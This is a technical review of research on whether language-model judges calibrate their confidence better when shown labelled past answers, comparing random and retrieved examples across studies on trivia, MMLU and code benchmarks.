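This experiment can't show how much five retrieved examples would help. The trained models learned from nearly 10,000 labelled answers per target, and the researchers removed parts from the training cases and the current case together. They didn't test removing parts from examples in a prompt. The size of each step also depends on the training. When the one-target version trained for as long as it kept improving, its accuracy with the full response rose from 79.2% to 82.2%, a gain nearly as large as some of the steps in the table.

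### Do models use the labels in a prompt?

All of this assumes that the judge uses the labels, and early research gave reasons to doubt that. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave language models sixteen examples of tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a text, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points. In most of their tests, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were possible and how to format the reply.

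This finding doesn't carry over directly to correctness labels. A model can see that a film review is favourable without a label, so it loses little information when the label is random. But the text often doesn't show whether Model T got an obscure date right, and then the label is the only source of that information. The researchers also scored the models' choices rather than their probabilities, so they would have missed a drop in confidence from 80% to 60%.

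Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran a harsher test by reversing the labels. If a model follows reversed labels, its accuracy should fall well below chance. The accuracy of small models barely changed, but that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Models with instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, kept to the usual meanings of the labels more than the same models without it. Nearly all judges today have this training, so they may give less weight to a label that contradicts their own judgement of a past answer.

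Later results show that labels affect smaller models too. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews with eight examples. The model got 92.5% right with true labels and 47.4% with reversed ones, so the labels clearly influenced it, although it didn't adopt the reversed meanings consistently. When the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, its accuracy was 40.6% without examples, 78.4% with true labels and 71.6% with reversed labels. Most of that improvement didn't depend on the labels being right, so an improvement over no examples is weak evidence that a model is using the labels.

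Examples that all have the same label can influence the judge too much. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, showed six small models, none of them instruction-tuned, eight examples with the same label and then a case that needed the other label. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels agreed and zero when all eight did. By the adjustment formula, five correct answers out of five should raise a confidence of 0.8 only to 0.9. A judge that answers in the same words as the labels, such as "yes" or "no" in P(True), seems more exposed to this problem than one that writes a percentage.

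### Do they give the labels the right weight?

Coin flips allow a more exact test because the ideal estimate is known. Gupta and colleagues found that models started with a bias towards heads but moved in roughly the right direction as they saw more flips. Their estimates improved considerably after three flips, but some error remained after a hundred.

The models also gave recent flips more weight than earlier ones. The researchers described this with a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies the weight of everything seen so far each time a new flip arrives. The best fit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.47. At that rate, five labels together have less weight than two undiscounted ones, and the last label has more than half of that weight. In the earlier example, with $p = 0.8$, $s = 5$ and one correct answer out of five, the formula without a discount gives 50% in any order. With this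 discount, the result would be 56% if the correct answer came last and 7% if it came first. So the weakest match would have the most influence if it came last in the prompt.

These numbers may not be exact for other tasks, because the researchers fitted the discount to a sequence in which the coin's bias changed halfway through, where favouring recent flips makes sense. But in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) also found that models make more use of labels that appear closer to the current case in ordinary labelling tasks.

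*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) kept the coin's bias fixed and compared seven open models' estimates with (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), which is the adjustment formula with $p = 0.5$ and $s = 2$. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%. A larger judge may therefore detect a pattern in the record more readily but still adjust its probability too far in response.

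Written reasoning helps a lot when the problem is fully specified. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and asked five models to work out which class a sample belonged to. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the exact rules linking each class to the experimental results. All five models updated their probabilities badly without reasoning. The three that supported reasoning came close to the exact answer when they used it, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

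A judge with a correctness record has a harder problem, because nobody gives it rules like those. It could easily apply the adjustment formula by reasoning, but it would still have to estimate how relevant each example is and how much weight to give its own initial judgement.

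## Can a model adjust its confidence from examples not matched to the question?

The simplest way to give a judge labelled examples is to use any that are available, without searching for ones that match the question. Such examples mainly convey the base rate of correct answers, so they should correct the judge's general level of confidence more than they improve its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiments so far are mostly consistent with this.

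### Random examples from the same test

The earliest evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who had four models answer questions and then judge their own answers by P(True). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, code and filling in a missing word. The models ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and none had been through the assistant training that tends to make models overconfident.

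In one version of the test, the prompt included twenty examples picked at random from the same set of questions. In the other, it included six examples that the researchers had written by hand and reused for every task. The paper calls this second version "zero-shot", although the term normally means a prompt without examples. In the main comparison, the prompt also included five of the judge's own attempts at the current question.

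With the six handwritten examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The largest model still gave clearly higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones, so its probabilities already contained much of the necessary information but were at the wrong level. With twenty random examples, its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC. The results appear only in graphs, so the exact size of the gain is hard to state.

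The mix of labels in the handwritten prompt may be one reason for the difference. Three of the six answers are marked true and three false, so a judge that inferred the base rate from them would start from 50% on every task, however often the model succeeded. Twenty examples from the task itself would give a better starting point if their labels had the same mix of true and false as the model's real answers. Kadavath and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two prompts also differ in the number of examples and in how closely they resemble the task.

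The researchers also used P(True) as a filter, keeping only the answers that scored above 50% and measuring how many of those were correct. On code and school mathematics, the six handwritten examples seemed to work better for this than twenty random ones, which the researchers put down to the length of the answers.

Examples also failed to remove a bias in how the largest model answered multiple-choice questions. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model chose it too rarely, even with five solved questions in the prompt, and increasing the number to twenty did not help. In another early experiment, they asked a model to write the percentage chance that it knew the answer to a question. They hoped examples would help it with unfamiliar kinds of question, but they saw no major gains and dropped the approach.

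### Contracts that cost money to fail

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learn from their own successes and failures when failure loses them money. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. The model stated how likely it was to succeed, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the code, and it gained a dollar if the program was correct or lost a dollar if not. The full history stayed in the prompt, so by the ninth contract it included the eight earlier offers and the result of each one the model had accepted.

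The researchers chose the contracts so that half of them were solvable. They took 271 tasks that all their models had solved and 193 that none had from a public set of programming tasks. Each sequence had nine tasks, and they used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks once. They slightly altered the sequences for two later models, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to keep the odds of a solvable task even.

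All the models stayed overconfident. Their average confidence on the ninth contract was still above 50%, although they could solve only half the tasks. GPT 4.1 barely changed its estimates. By the adjustment formula, a model that starts at 90% confidence with $s = 5$ should drop to about 65% after four successes in eight attempts.

AUROC rose only slightly for most models, and for several of the smaller ones it fell. Yet the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. The arithmetic of the contracts explains how profit can rise without any improvement in AUROC. If a model accepts a share $t$ of the solvable contracts and a share $f$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

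$$\tfrac{1}{2}t - \tfrac{1}{2}f.$$

A model that accepts everything has $t = f = 1$ and earns nothing. Suppose it becomes more cautious and accepts only the contracts it is most confident about, which are 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones. It now earns 20 cents per contract, although it ranks the contracts as before. If it declined half the contracts at random, it would still earn nothing, so caution increases earnings only if the model's confidence already carried some information about which contracts are solvable.

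Claude Sonnet 3.5 followed this pattern closely. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of what it was offered, down from a much higher share, while its average confidence fell by much less and its AUROC didn't improve. Acceptance fell more than confidence because the models' choices fitted a cut-off on their stated confidence almost perfectly, and all the models were risk-averse. A small fall in confidence could therefore push many contracts below the cut-off.

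Three features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to labelled examples in general. First, the instructions told models to treat any contract they accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence, and to be more careful afterwards. Some of their caution may therefore come from following that instruction rather than from working out a success rate. Second, a model never learned whether it could have solved a contract it had declined, so its record could show overconfidence but not excessive caution. Third, the models had to estimate their chances before reasoning or writing any code, which made it harder for them to tell the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

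Another experiment by Barkan and colleagues suggests that being told the outcomes mattered, and that experience alone would have had less effect. Ten models attempted 499 software repairs, each needing many steps, and stated their confidence after every step without being told whether earlier repairs had succeeded. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The tasks in the two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the Sonnet models were among those that had learned the most caution from the contracts.

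### Replaying fifty scored rounds

A record can also include the judge's past confidence, which Xiao and colleagues' retrieved examples leave out. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had each model play a game of fifty multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In each round, the model chose an answer, stated its confidence, and received a score that depended on both. The researchers then put a replay of all fifty rounds in the prompt before every new question and asked the model to answer and state its confidence.

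For each round of the game, the replay gives the letter the model chose, its confidence, the correct letter and the score, followed by running averages and a verdict. It omits the text of the questions. In the first round of one published replay, the model chose B with 80% confidence when the answer was A. It lost 57 points, and the entry ends with the verdict that the model is currently overconfident. A judge can learn from such a record how often it was right, how confident it was, and whether it had sounded too sure, but not which subjects it is bad at.

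The researchers tested four models on TriviaQA, on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten options) and on GSM8K (word problems in school mathematics). Their full method adds a request to think step by step, so they also tested the replay and the reasoning separately. The averages are:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | .635 | .311 | .318 | .641 |
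| With replay | .626 | .279 | .288 | .658 |
| With reasoning | .778 | .166 | .176 | .692 |
| With both | .774 | .130 | .166 | .677 |

The full method cut ECE by 58%, reasoning alone by 47%, and the replay alone by only 10%. Much of the improvement from reasoning came from more accurate answers, not better judgement of confidence. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the mathematics problems without reasoning first, it got 13% right while stating very high confidence. With reasoning it got 85% right, so high confidence was roughly appropriate. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the same problems rose from 30% to 95%. These two cases account for nearly two thirds of the full method's average fall in ECE.

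Leaving them out gives a fairer picture of the replay's effect. Across the ten other combinations of model and test, average ECE in the published figures was 0.222 with the question only, 0.192 with the replay, 0.183 with reasoning and 0.144 with both. The replay lowered ECE by a modest 0.03 to 0.04 whether or not the model reasoned.

The effect on ranking was much less favourable. Adding the replay to reasoning lowered ECE in all twelve combinations but also lowered AUROC in eight of them. Without reasoning, the replay raised AUROC for Llama and Gemma and lowered it for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B on every test. Llama and Gemma started with AUROCs close to 0.5 on several tests, perhaps because they gave nearly every answer the same high confidence. A prompt that made them vary their confidence at all could have raised AUROC on those tests.

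On TriviaQA, adding the replay to reasoning lowered Llama's ECE from 0.156 to 0.093, but it also lowered its AUROC from 0.733 to 0.656. Llama's skill score, calculated from the published accuracy and Brier score, stayed at about 0.03. On the same test, Gemma's ECE fell from 0.153 to 0.075 and its skill score rose from about −0.13 to 0.02.

By the same calculation, the full method's highest skill score across all twelve combinations is about 0.03. Someone who knew a model's accuracy on one of these tests could have given that accuracy as the confidence for every answer and scored almost as well. A user often doesn't know the accuracy on a new kind of question, though, and the replay came from a different test. The method succeeds by bringing confidence nearer to the right level, and the individual confidences add very little beyond that.

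Transfer between tests can also worsen calibration. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20B answered about 94% correctly and was almost perfectly calibrated without help, with an ECE of 0.011. The replay alone raised the ECE to 0.049. The record of failures on questions designed to mislead probably made the model underconfident on problems it usually answered correctly.

### Does the length or the scoring of the game matter?

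If the replay worked by giving the model an accurate estimate of its success rate, a longer game should work better. Fang and colleagues tried four lengths with two of the models on two of the tests, always with reasoning. The average ECE was 0.177 with 10 rounds, 0.183 with 25, 0.178 with 50 and 0.198 with 100. Longer games did no better than ten rounds, and results varied enough between repeated runs that the small differences mean little.

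If a model is right 65% of the time, its measured accuracy over ten answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Ten rounds were still enough, which suggests that the models mostly learned that they were overconfident. A short record can show this when the overconfidence is large. The verdict at the end of each round may have been enough for this. The researchers didn't test a prompt with the verdict but no rounds, so it is unclear whether the rounds add anything.

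They did compare two ways of scoring the game. The main one is logarithmic. With four options and a stated confidence $p$, the score is

$$\log_2(4p) \ \text{ if correct}, \qquad \log_2\!\left(\frac{4(1-p)}{3}\right) \ \text{ if wrong},$$

which the replay multiplies by 30 to make it easier to read. A confidence of 90% earns 55 points for a correct answer and loses 87 for a wrong one. At 99% the figures are 60 and 187. Suppose the model's true chance of being right is 60%. Stating 60% earns about 12 points on average, stating 90% loses about 2, and stating 99% loses about 39. A rule is *strictly proper* if the true probability always earns the highest expected score, and the logarithmic rule has this property over the range of confidence that the game allows.

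The alternative pays $p - \tfrac{1}{4}$ for a correct answer and takes away the same amount for a wrong one. The paper calls this strictly proper too, but it isn't. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is

$$q\left(p - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) - (1-q)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = (2q - 1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{4}\right).$$

When $q$ is above one half, the expected score increases with $p$. A model that is right 60% of the time would therefore get the highest expected score by stating the highest confidence allowed, so the scores reward the overconfidence that the game should correct.

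A model that learned to maximise its score would therefore have become more overconfident under the second rule. But the two rules gave nearly the same results, with an average difference of 0.011 in ECE. This suggests that the scores hardly mattered, and that the models responded to the rest of the replay, which showed their mistakes, their average confidence and the verdict. The paper takes the result as a sign that any proper rule works, but this reading is weaker because one of the two rules isn't proper.

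The game needs labels, namely the right answers to the fifty questions, although the paper describes the method as requiring no labelled calibration set. Fang and colleagues left post-hoc calibration out of their comparison on the grounds that it needs labelled data, so their results can't show whether fifty labels are better used for a replay or for a fitted formula.

### Three examples on two tests

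Smaller sets of examples have had smaller and less consistent effects. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models, before they answered a question, how likely they were to answer it correctly. To find the true likelihood, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and counted the share that were right. Their Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and this share. They then added three examples from the same test's training questions.

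The "constant" columns in the table below give the score for always stating the model's average test accuracy as its confidence, calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Model | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, three examples | TriviaQA, constant | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, three examples | GSM8K, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | .272 | .280 | .191 | .0444 | .0423 | .041 |
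| Qwen3-8B | .246 | .272 | .192 | .0455 | .0429 | .041 |
| gpt-oss-20b | .120 | .122 | .158 | .0247 | .0237 | .027 |

The examples improved all three scores on the mathematics problems, by 4 to 6%, and worsened all three on trivia, by 1 to 11%. Olmo and Qwen did worse than the constant on both tests, though the examples closed most of the gap on mathematics. On trivia, the examples widened it. Only gpt-oss-20b did better than the constant on both tests, and it also did so without examples.

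Yang and colleagues don't say what the three examples contain. They could be past answers with correctness labels, or questions paired with the confidence that the model should have stated, and a model would learn different things from each. If they show outcomes, the difference between the tests is easy to explain. The models got about 94% of the mathematics problems right, so three random outcomes would usually all be successes and would reflect the models' accuracy fairly well. On trivia they got between 49 and 65% right, so three outcomes could easily misrepresent their accuracy. The paper gives no ranking measure for this comparison, so readers can't tell whether the examples changed the order of the confidences or only their level. On trivia, classifiers that the researchers trained on the models' internal activations scored better than the three-example prompts for all three models.

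### Feedback that says only right or wrong

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models feedback on a memory task borrowed from psychology. The model read a series of word pairs. In some pairs the researchers supplied both words, and in others the model supplied the second word itself. Later in the same conversation, the model said who had supplied each second word and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. In half the runs, the researchers told it after each judgement whether it was right. The experiment covered six models and 72,000 judgements.

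Without feedback, the models were strongly biased towards crediting words to the researchers. They correctly attributed about 76% of the words the researchers supplied but only 38% of their own. Feedback removed almost all of this bias, and the models then correctly attributed about 57% of each kind. Their overall accuracy was about 57% with or without feedback. Averaged over the six models, feedback corrected the bias without improving their ability to tell the two kinds of word apart.

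Feedback also lowered the models' confidence, especially about the words they had supplied themselves, but it didn't make their confidence more informative. On the six-point scale, the models rated their correct judgements 0.06 points higher than their wrong ones without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. Both differences are too small to be useful. Within each kind of word, feedback weakened the link between confidence and correctness in most models. This link was measurable in fewer than half of all cases, because in the rest the model was always right, always wrong or always equally confident.

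The models differed greatly in ways the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 became better at telling the two kinds of word apart with feedback, but its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.34 in the shorter version of the task, so it was usually more confident in its wrong judgements than in its right ones. Gemma 3 12B began to swap the two answers systematically. Models also miscopied the supplied words more often with feedback, so the extra messages may simply have made the conversation harder to follow.

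This test measured memory for who said what, and a judge of factual answers has more information to use. But Ranjan and colleagues point out that the feedback showed that a judgement was wrong without showing why, and a record of correctness labels may have the same limitation. Weather forecasters, whom they mention for comparison, also learn only whether it rained, but they can compare the outcome with everything they knew about the weather that day. Similarly, a judge may learn more from a wrong answer if the prompt includes the full response, so that it can look for signs of the mistake.

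### Why the level moves more than the order

The adjustment formula shows why unmatched examples should have this effect. Suppose the prompt contains the same five examples for every answer, three of them correct, and $s$ is 5. A confidence of 90% becomes (4.5 + 3) / 10 = 75%, and one of 60% stays at 60%. All other confidences move towards 60%, the share of examples that are correct, but the order of the answers by confidence stays the same, so AUROC can't change.

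In practice AUROC can fall, because models tend to state round numbers. With twenty examples, twelve of them correct, confidences of 95% and 90% become 67% and 66%. A judge that rounds to the nearest five would state 65% for both, losing a difference that may have been informative. This may partly explain why adding the replay to reasoning lowered AUROC in most of Fang and colleagues' tests.

Picking new random examples for each answer would be worse, because luck could change how the answers rank. If an answer with 90% confidence gets two correct examples out of five, the formula lowers its confidence to 65%. If another answer with 70% confidence gets five out of five, it rises to 85% and overtakes the first. Anyone using unmatched examples should choose one set, large enough to reflect the base rate, and use it for every answer. Changing the examples makes sense only if the choice depends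 on the answer, as it does when a search finds similar past cases.

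## How much does matching the examples to the question help?

Two studies have given a judge labelled examples chosen for their similarity to the current answer. In both, the matched examples usually improved the judge's ranking of answers and its calibration, whereas unmatched examples mostly improve calibration alone. The gains were moderate and depended on the task and the judge. Only one of the studies also tested random examples, so only that one directly shows how much the matching helped.

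### Past completions as examples for code

In the earlier test, Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 complete a line in each of 1,988 functions from DyPyBench, a collection of 50 popular open-source Python projects with their test suites. A completion counted as correct if all the project's tests passed, which happened 33% of the time. GPT-3.5 then judged its own completions by the adjusted form of P(True). Its prompt contained either no examples, five random past completions with their labels, or the five most similar ones according to BM25, the word-matching formula.

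The researchers report each result before and after Platt scaling, a post-hoc calibration method that fits a two-parameter curve to labelled answers. They fitted the curve on four fifths of the completions, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every completion had a rescaled confidence.

| Examples in the prompt | Brier | Skill | ECE | Brier, rescaled | Skill, rescaled | ECE, rescaled |
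|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.00 | not given |
| Five random | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.00 | not given |
| Five matched | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The researchers left out two of the rescaled ECEs because they would be misleadingly close to zero for a judge with no skill.

Without examples, GPT-3.5 did worse than it would have by always stating the base rate of 33%. Random examples made it do even worse, and only examples matched to the question made it do better than always stating the base rate.

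Sampling noise may explain much of the harm from random examples. GPT-3.5's score of −0.29 is not far from the −0.2 expected of a judge that reports the share of correct answers among five random examples as its confidence. At a success rate of 33%, all five examples are wrong 13% of the time, and a run of identical labels can pull a judge strongly towards that label. This explanation assumes that Spiess and colleagues drew a new random set for every completion, but they don't say whether they did.

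### Where the figure of 0.15 comes from

Spiess and colleagues say in their introduction that labelled examples raised the skill score from 0 to 0.15, with confidences rescaled in both cases. Without rescaling, adding matched examples to the prompt raises the score from −0.15 to 0.08, which is a bigger improvement but a lower final score. Reaching 0.15 requires using the labels twice, once in the prompt and once to fit the rescaling curve. For comparison, the researchers mention that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight reported a skill score of about 0.13 for World Cup matches.

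The rescaled scores also show what kind of information the examples added. Platt scaling keeps the order of the confidences if the fitted curve slopes upwards. If that order carries no information, rescaling moves every confidence to the base rate and the skill score is zero.

This happened with no examples and with random ones. Without examples, the judge's AUROC was 0.53, which confirms that it was close to chance. With matched examples, the rescaled score was 0.15, so the confidences must have carried information about which completions were correct, and nearly all of that information came from the examples.

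### Much smaller gains on programming exercises

The appendix to the same paper has results for two sets of short, self-contained programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. GPT-3.5 solved 65% of the 164 problems in HumanEval and 72% of the 880 in MBPP. The skill scores for its judgements of its own solutions were:

| Examples in the prompt | HumanEval | HumanEval, rescaled | MBPP | MBPP, rescaled |
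|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Five random | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| Five matched | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Here random examples helped, and matching added another 0.07 on one set and 0.03 on the other. After rescaling, matched examples were 0.02 ahead of random ones on HumanEval and 0.02 behind on MBPP, differences too small to mean much with so few problems. On these exercises, matching mostly brought the confidences closer to the right level, which a fitted curve could do just as well.

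One likely reason for the contrast with DyPyBench is that GPT-3.5 could judge solutions to the exercises fairly well without examples, with an AUROC of 0.74 on HumanEval and 0.73 on MBPP. Labelled examples should help most when the model would otherwise be guessing, as GPT-3.5 was on DyPyBench.

The records also differed. DyPyBench has about 40 functions per project, and Spiess and colleagues excluded only the current completion's own label from the search. Code within a project shares many unusual names, so BM25 probably often returned completions from the same project. Some projects are presumably easier to complete than others, so five labels from one project would indicate how often GPT-3.5 succeeds there. They might also show that a project's tests are unreliable. About 7% of the completions that matched the original line exactly still failed a test, and earlier work on the benchmark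 had found test failures in only 19 of the 50 projects. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of separate exercises, so even similar problems have less in common than functions from one project.

A coding assistant could use this project information, because it would normally have a record of past completions in the same codebase. But the gain might disappear on a new project. Repeating the test using only examples from other projects would show how much of the gain carries over.

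Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, took this precaution when they fitted Platt scaling, using different code repositories for fitting and testing. Two of them had also worked on the DyPyBench experiment. As in that experiment, they retrieved examples with BM25, but they used them to help models write code summaries, not judge them. They then asked the models to rate their own summaries from 1 to 4, either with no examples or with four from a separate set of human ratings. The ratings were poorly calibrated either way. When they tried P(True) without examples, 94% of GPT-3.5's confidences were above 0.9, although fewer than a quarter of its summaries were similar enough to human ones to count as correct.

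### Two judges on general questions

Xiao and colleagues tested matched examples on MMLU and TriviaQA with two judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The target models were Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-27B. The search doesn't depend on the judge, so both judges should have received the same five examples for each answer.

Each cell in the table gives the result without examples, then with them. The accuracy figures presumably count any confidence above 50% as a prediction that the answer is correct.

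| Questions | Judge | Target model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen3-32B | Llama3.1-8B | .780 → .811 | .161 → .103 | .833 → .862 |
| MMLU | Qwen3-32B | Gemma3-27B | .807 → .833 | .166 → .119 | .725 → .796 |
| MMLU | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | .764 → .743 | .160 → .166 | .805 → .785 |
| MMLU | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-27B | .797 → .798 | .160 → .155 | .738 → .726 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-32B | Llama3.1-8B | .815 → .840 | .151 → .109 | .856 → .877 |
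| TriviaQA | Qwen3-32B | Gemma3-27B | .831 → .843 | .154 → .128 | .747 → .785 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | .834 → .827 | .136 → .119 | .821 → .855 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-27B | .825 → .826 | .158 → .145 | .687 → .755 |

With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the examples improved all three measures in all four comparisons. The largest gain in AUROC was for Gemma3-27B's answers to MMLU. There, the examples reduced how often the judge ranked a random wrong answer above a random correct one from 27.5% to 20.4%, counting ties as half.

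Always predicting "correct" would be right 78.8% of the time on the same answers. The judge beat this by 1.9 points without examples and by 4.5 points with them, so the examples more than doubled its margin over that baseline.

Even with the examples, Qwen3-32B was still far from calibrated, with an ECE between 0.10 and 0.13, while correctness models trained on the same kind of labels had ECEs below 0.04. Xiao and colleagues don't report Brier scores for these tests, so we can't calculate skill scores or compare the gains directly with those on code.

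The paper's text overstates one of these results. It reports that examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Gemma3-27B's answers by 4.6% and cut ECE by 7.8%, compared with the same method without examples. The paper's table shows changes of 2.6 and 4.7 points. The difference in ECE between Qwen3-32B with examples and the P(True) baseline in the table's first row is 7.8 points, so the text may have used the wrong comparison.

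The paper gives no error bars for these results, but they can be roughly estimated from the size of the test sets. An accuracy of about 80% measured on 3,500 answers has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 1 point. The real uncertainty should be somewhat smaller because both prompts were tested on the same answers. Qwen3-32B's accuracy gains of 2.6 and 3.1 points on MMLU are therefore unlikely to be chance. Qwen3-8B's loss of 2.1 points on Llama3.1-8B's answers is probably real too, so the examples may have harmed its judgements.

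AUROC changed more favourably for Gemma3-27B's answers than for Llama3.1-8B's with both judges and both sets of questions. Gemma3-27B's mistakes were also harder to detect. Without examples, the judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.75 for its answers and from 0.81 to 0.86 for Llama3.1-8B's. This pattern fits the results on code, where matched examples helped most when the judge could learn little from the answer itself.

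### Does the judge need a minimum level of ability?

Qwen3-8B showed no clear gain on MMLU. Xiao and colleagues concluded that a judge may need a minimum level of ability to benefit from examples. The MMLU results suggest this too, since the larger judge benefited from the same examples. Without examples, the larger judge ranked Gemma3-27B's answers no better than the smaller one did (0.725 against 0.738). With examples, the larger judge did clearly better, at 0.796, while the smaller judge did not improve (0.726).

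The TriviaQA results in the paper's appendix don't support a general minimum. Qwen3-8B's accuracy hardly changed, but its AUROC rose by 0.034 for Llama3.1-8B's answers and by 0.068 for Gemma3-27B's. Qwen3-32B's AUROC rose less on the same answers, by 0.021 and 0.038.

AUROC can rise without any change in accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each confidence falls. Suppose a judge gives 95% confidence to both a correct answer and a wrong one. If the examples lead it to lower its confidence in the wrong answer to 70%, the correct answer now ranks higher, which raises AUROC. The judge still predicts that both are correct, so its accuracy is the same. The new confidences are more useful to someone deciding which answers to check first.

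Qwen3-8B's calibration on TriviaQA also improved. Its ECE fell only slightly, by 0.017 and 0.013. Xiao and colleagues also report a measure that squares the gaps between confidence and observed accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. On that measure, Qwen3-8B's error fell from 0.323 to 0.234 for Llama3.1-8B's answers and from 0.344 to 0.254 for Gemma3-27B's, while Qwen3-32B's fell by only about 0.03 on each. The examples seem to have corrected some of the smaller judge's worst errors but left much of its ordinary overconfidence.

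On TriviaQA, giving the smaller judge examples worked about as well as switching to the larger judge without them. The smaller judge with examples had an AUROC of 0.855 on Llama3.1-8B's answers and 0.755 on Gemma3-27B's, while the larger judge without examples had 0.856 and 0.747. Someone who can't run the larger model could therefore rank answers about as well by giving the smaller one examples, though the prompt would be longer.

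So the ability a judge needs seems to depend on the task. MMLU may require a more capable judge because its examples are longer. Five examples contain roughly 1,000 tokens of responses, compared with 350 on TriviaQA, and far more when the responses include worked mathematics. A small model might lose track of the current answer in that much text. Judging whether a past mistake in organic chemistry, for example, is relevant to a new question may also be harder than recognising that two trivia questions are about the same subject. Shortening the MMLU examples would help separate these explanations.

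GPT-3.5 is further evidence against a general minimum, because it gained a great deal from matched examples on DyPyBench despite being much older than Qwen3-8B and doing no reasoning before judging. Xiao and colleagues tested only two judges from one family, so their experiments can show that the smaller one failed on a particular task, but not where a threshold lies or whether it depends on size.

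### Is it the matching that helps?

Xiao and colleagues didn't test random examples, so part of the gain may come from showing the judge the base rate and the marking standard rather than from matching the examples to the question. The instructions may also have contributed, because only the prompt with examples told the judge to consider the target model's past performance and adjust its estimate. This might have made the judge more cautious even if the examples were useless.

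The falls in ECE are weak evidence for matching. By the adjustment formula with $s = 5$, five examples that revealed nothing but the base rate would halve the gap between a judge's average confidence and that rate:

$$\frac{5p + 5b}{10} - b = \frac{p - b}{2},$$

where $p$ is the average confidence and $b$ the base rate. Qwen3-32B's ECE fell by between 17 and 36%, so knowledge of the base rate could in principle account for the whole improvement.

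Learning the base rate is a weaker explanation for the gains in AUROC, because it shouldn't change the order of the confidences much. It could still raise AUROC somewhat by leading the judge to use a wider range of numbers, which would break ties. But when Fang and colleagues added an unmatched record to a prompt that already asked for reasoning, AUROC fell more often than it rose. With matched examples, it rose in six of eight comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.07, so most of that gain probably came from what was specific to the retrieved examples.

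On DyPyBench, only the matched examples improved the ranking, not the random ones, which supports this conclusion. On HumanEval and MBPP, however, random examples did about as well after rescaling, which is a reason for caution. Neither study shows how often random examples would produce the same gains on general questions.

Neither study shuffled the labels among the matched examples, so it is unclear whether the judges used each example's label or only the examples' content and the number marked correct.

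Another test would leave the examples out of the judge's prompt. A program could take the confidence the judge states without examples, find the five nearest past answers, and use the adjustment formula to combine that confidence with the share of those answers that were correct. If this worked as well as putting the examples in the prompt, there would be no benefit to showing them to the judge. The prompt would also be a fifth as long. With examples, Qwen3-32B took about 2.6 seconds per answer, or roughly two and a half hours for a full MMLU test. Much of that time must have gone on written reasoning, though, which the prompt without examples also requires.

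### More examples, other questions and newer judges

Both studies used five examples, so they don't show whether two would be enough or twenty would be better. On MMLU, the record averages about 170 answers for each of 57 subjects, so twenty examples could often come from the question's subject, though not necessarily from its narrow topic.

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) studied ordinary classification, where the examples show the right label for each text rather than whether a past answer was correct. Accuracy generally rose as the prompt included more examples, but calibration error changed erratically and sometimes got worse. A judge given more examples might likewise get better at predicting which answers are correct without stating better-calibrated percentages.

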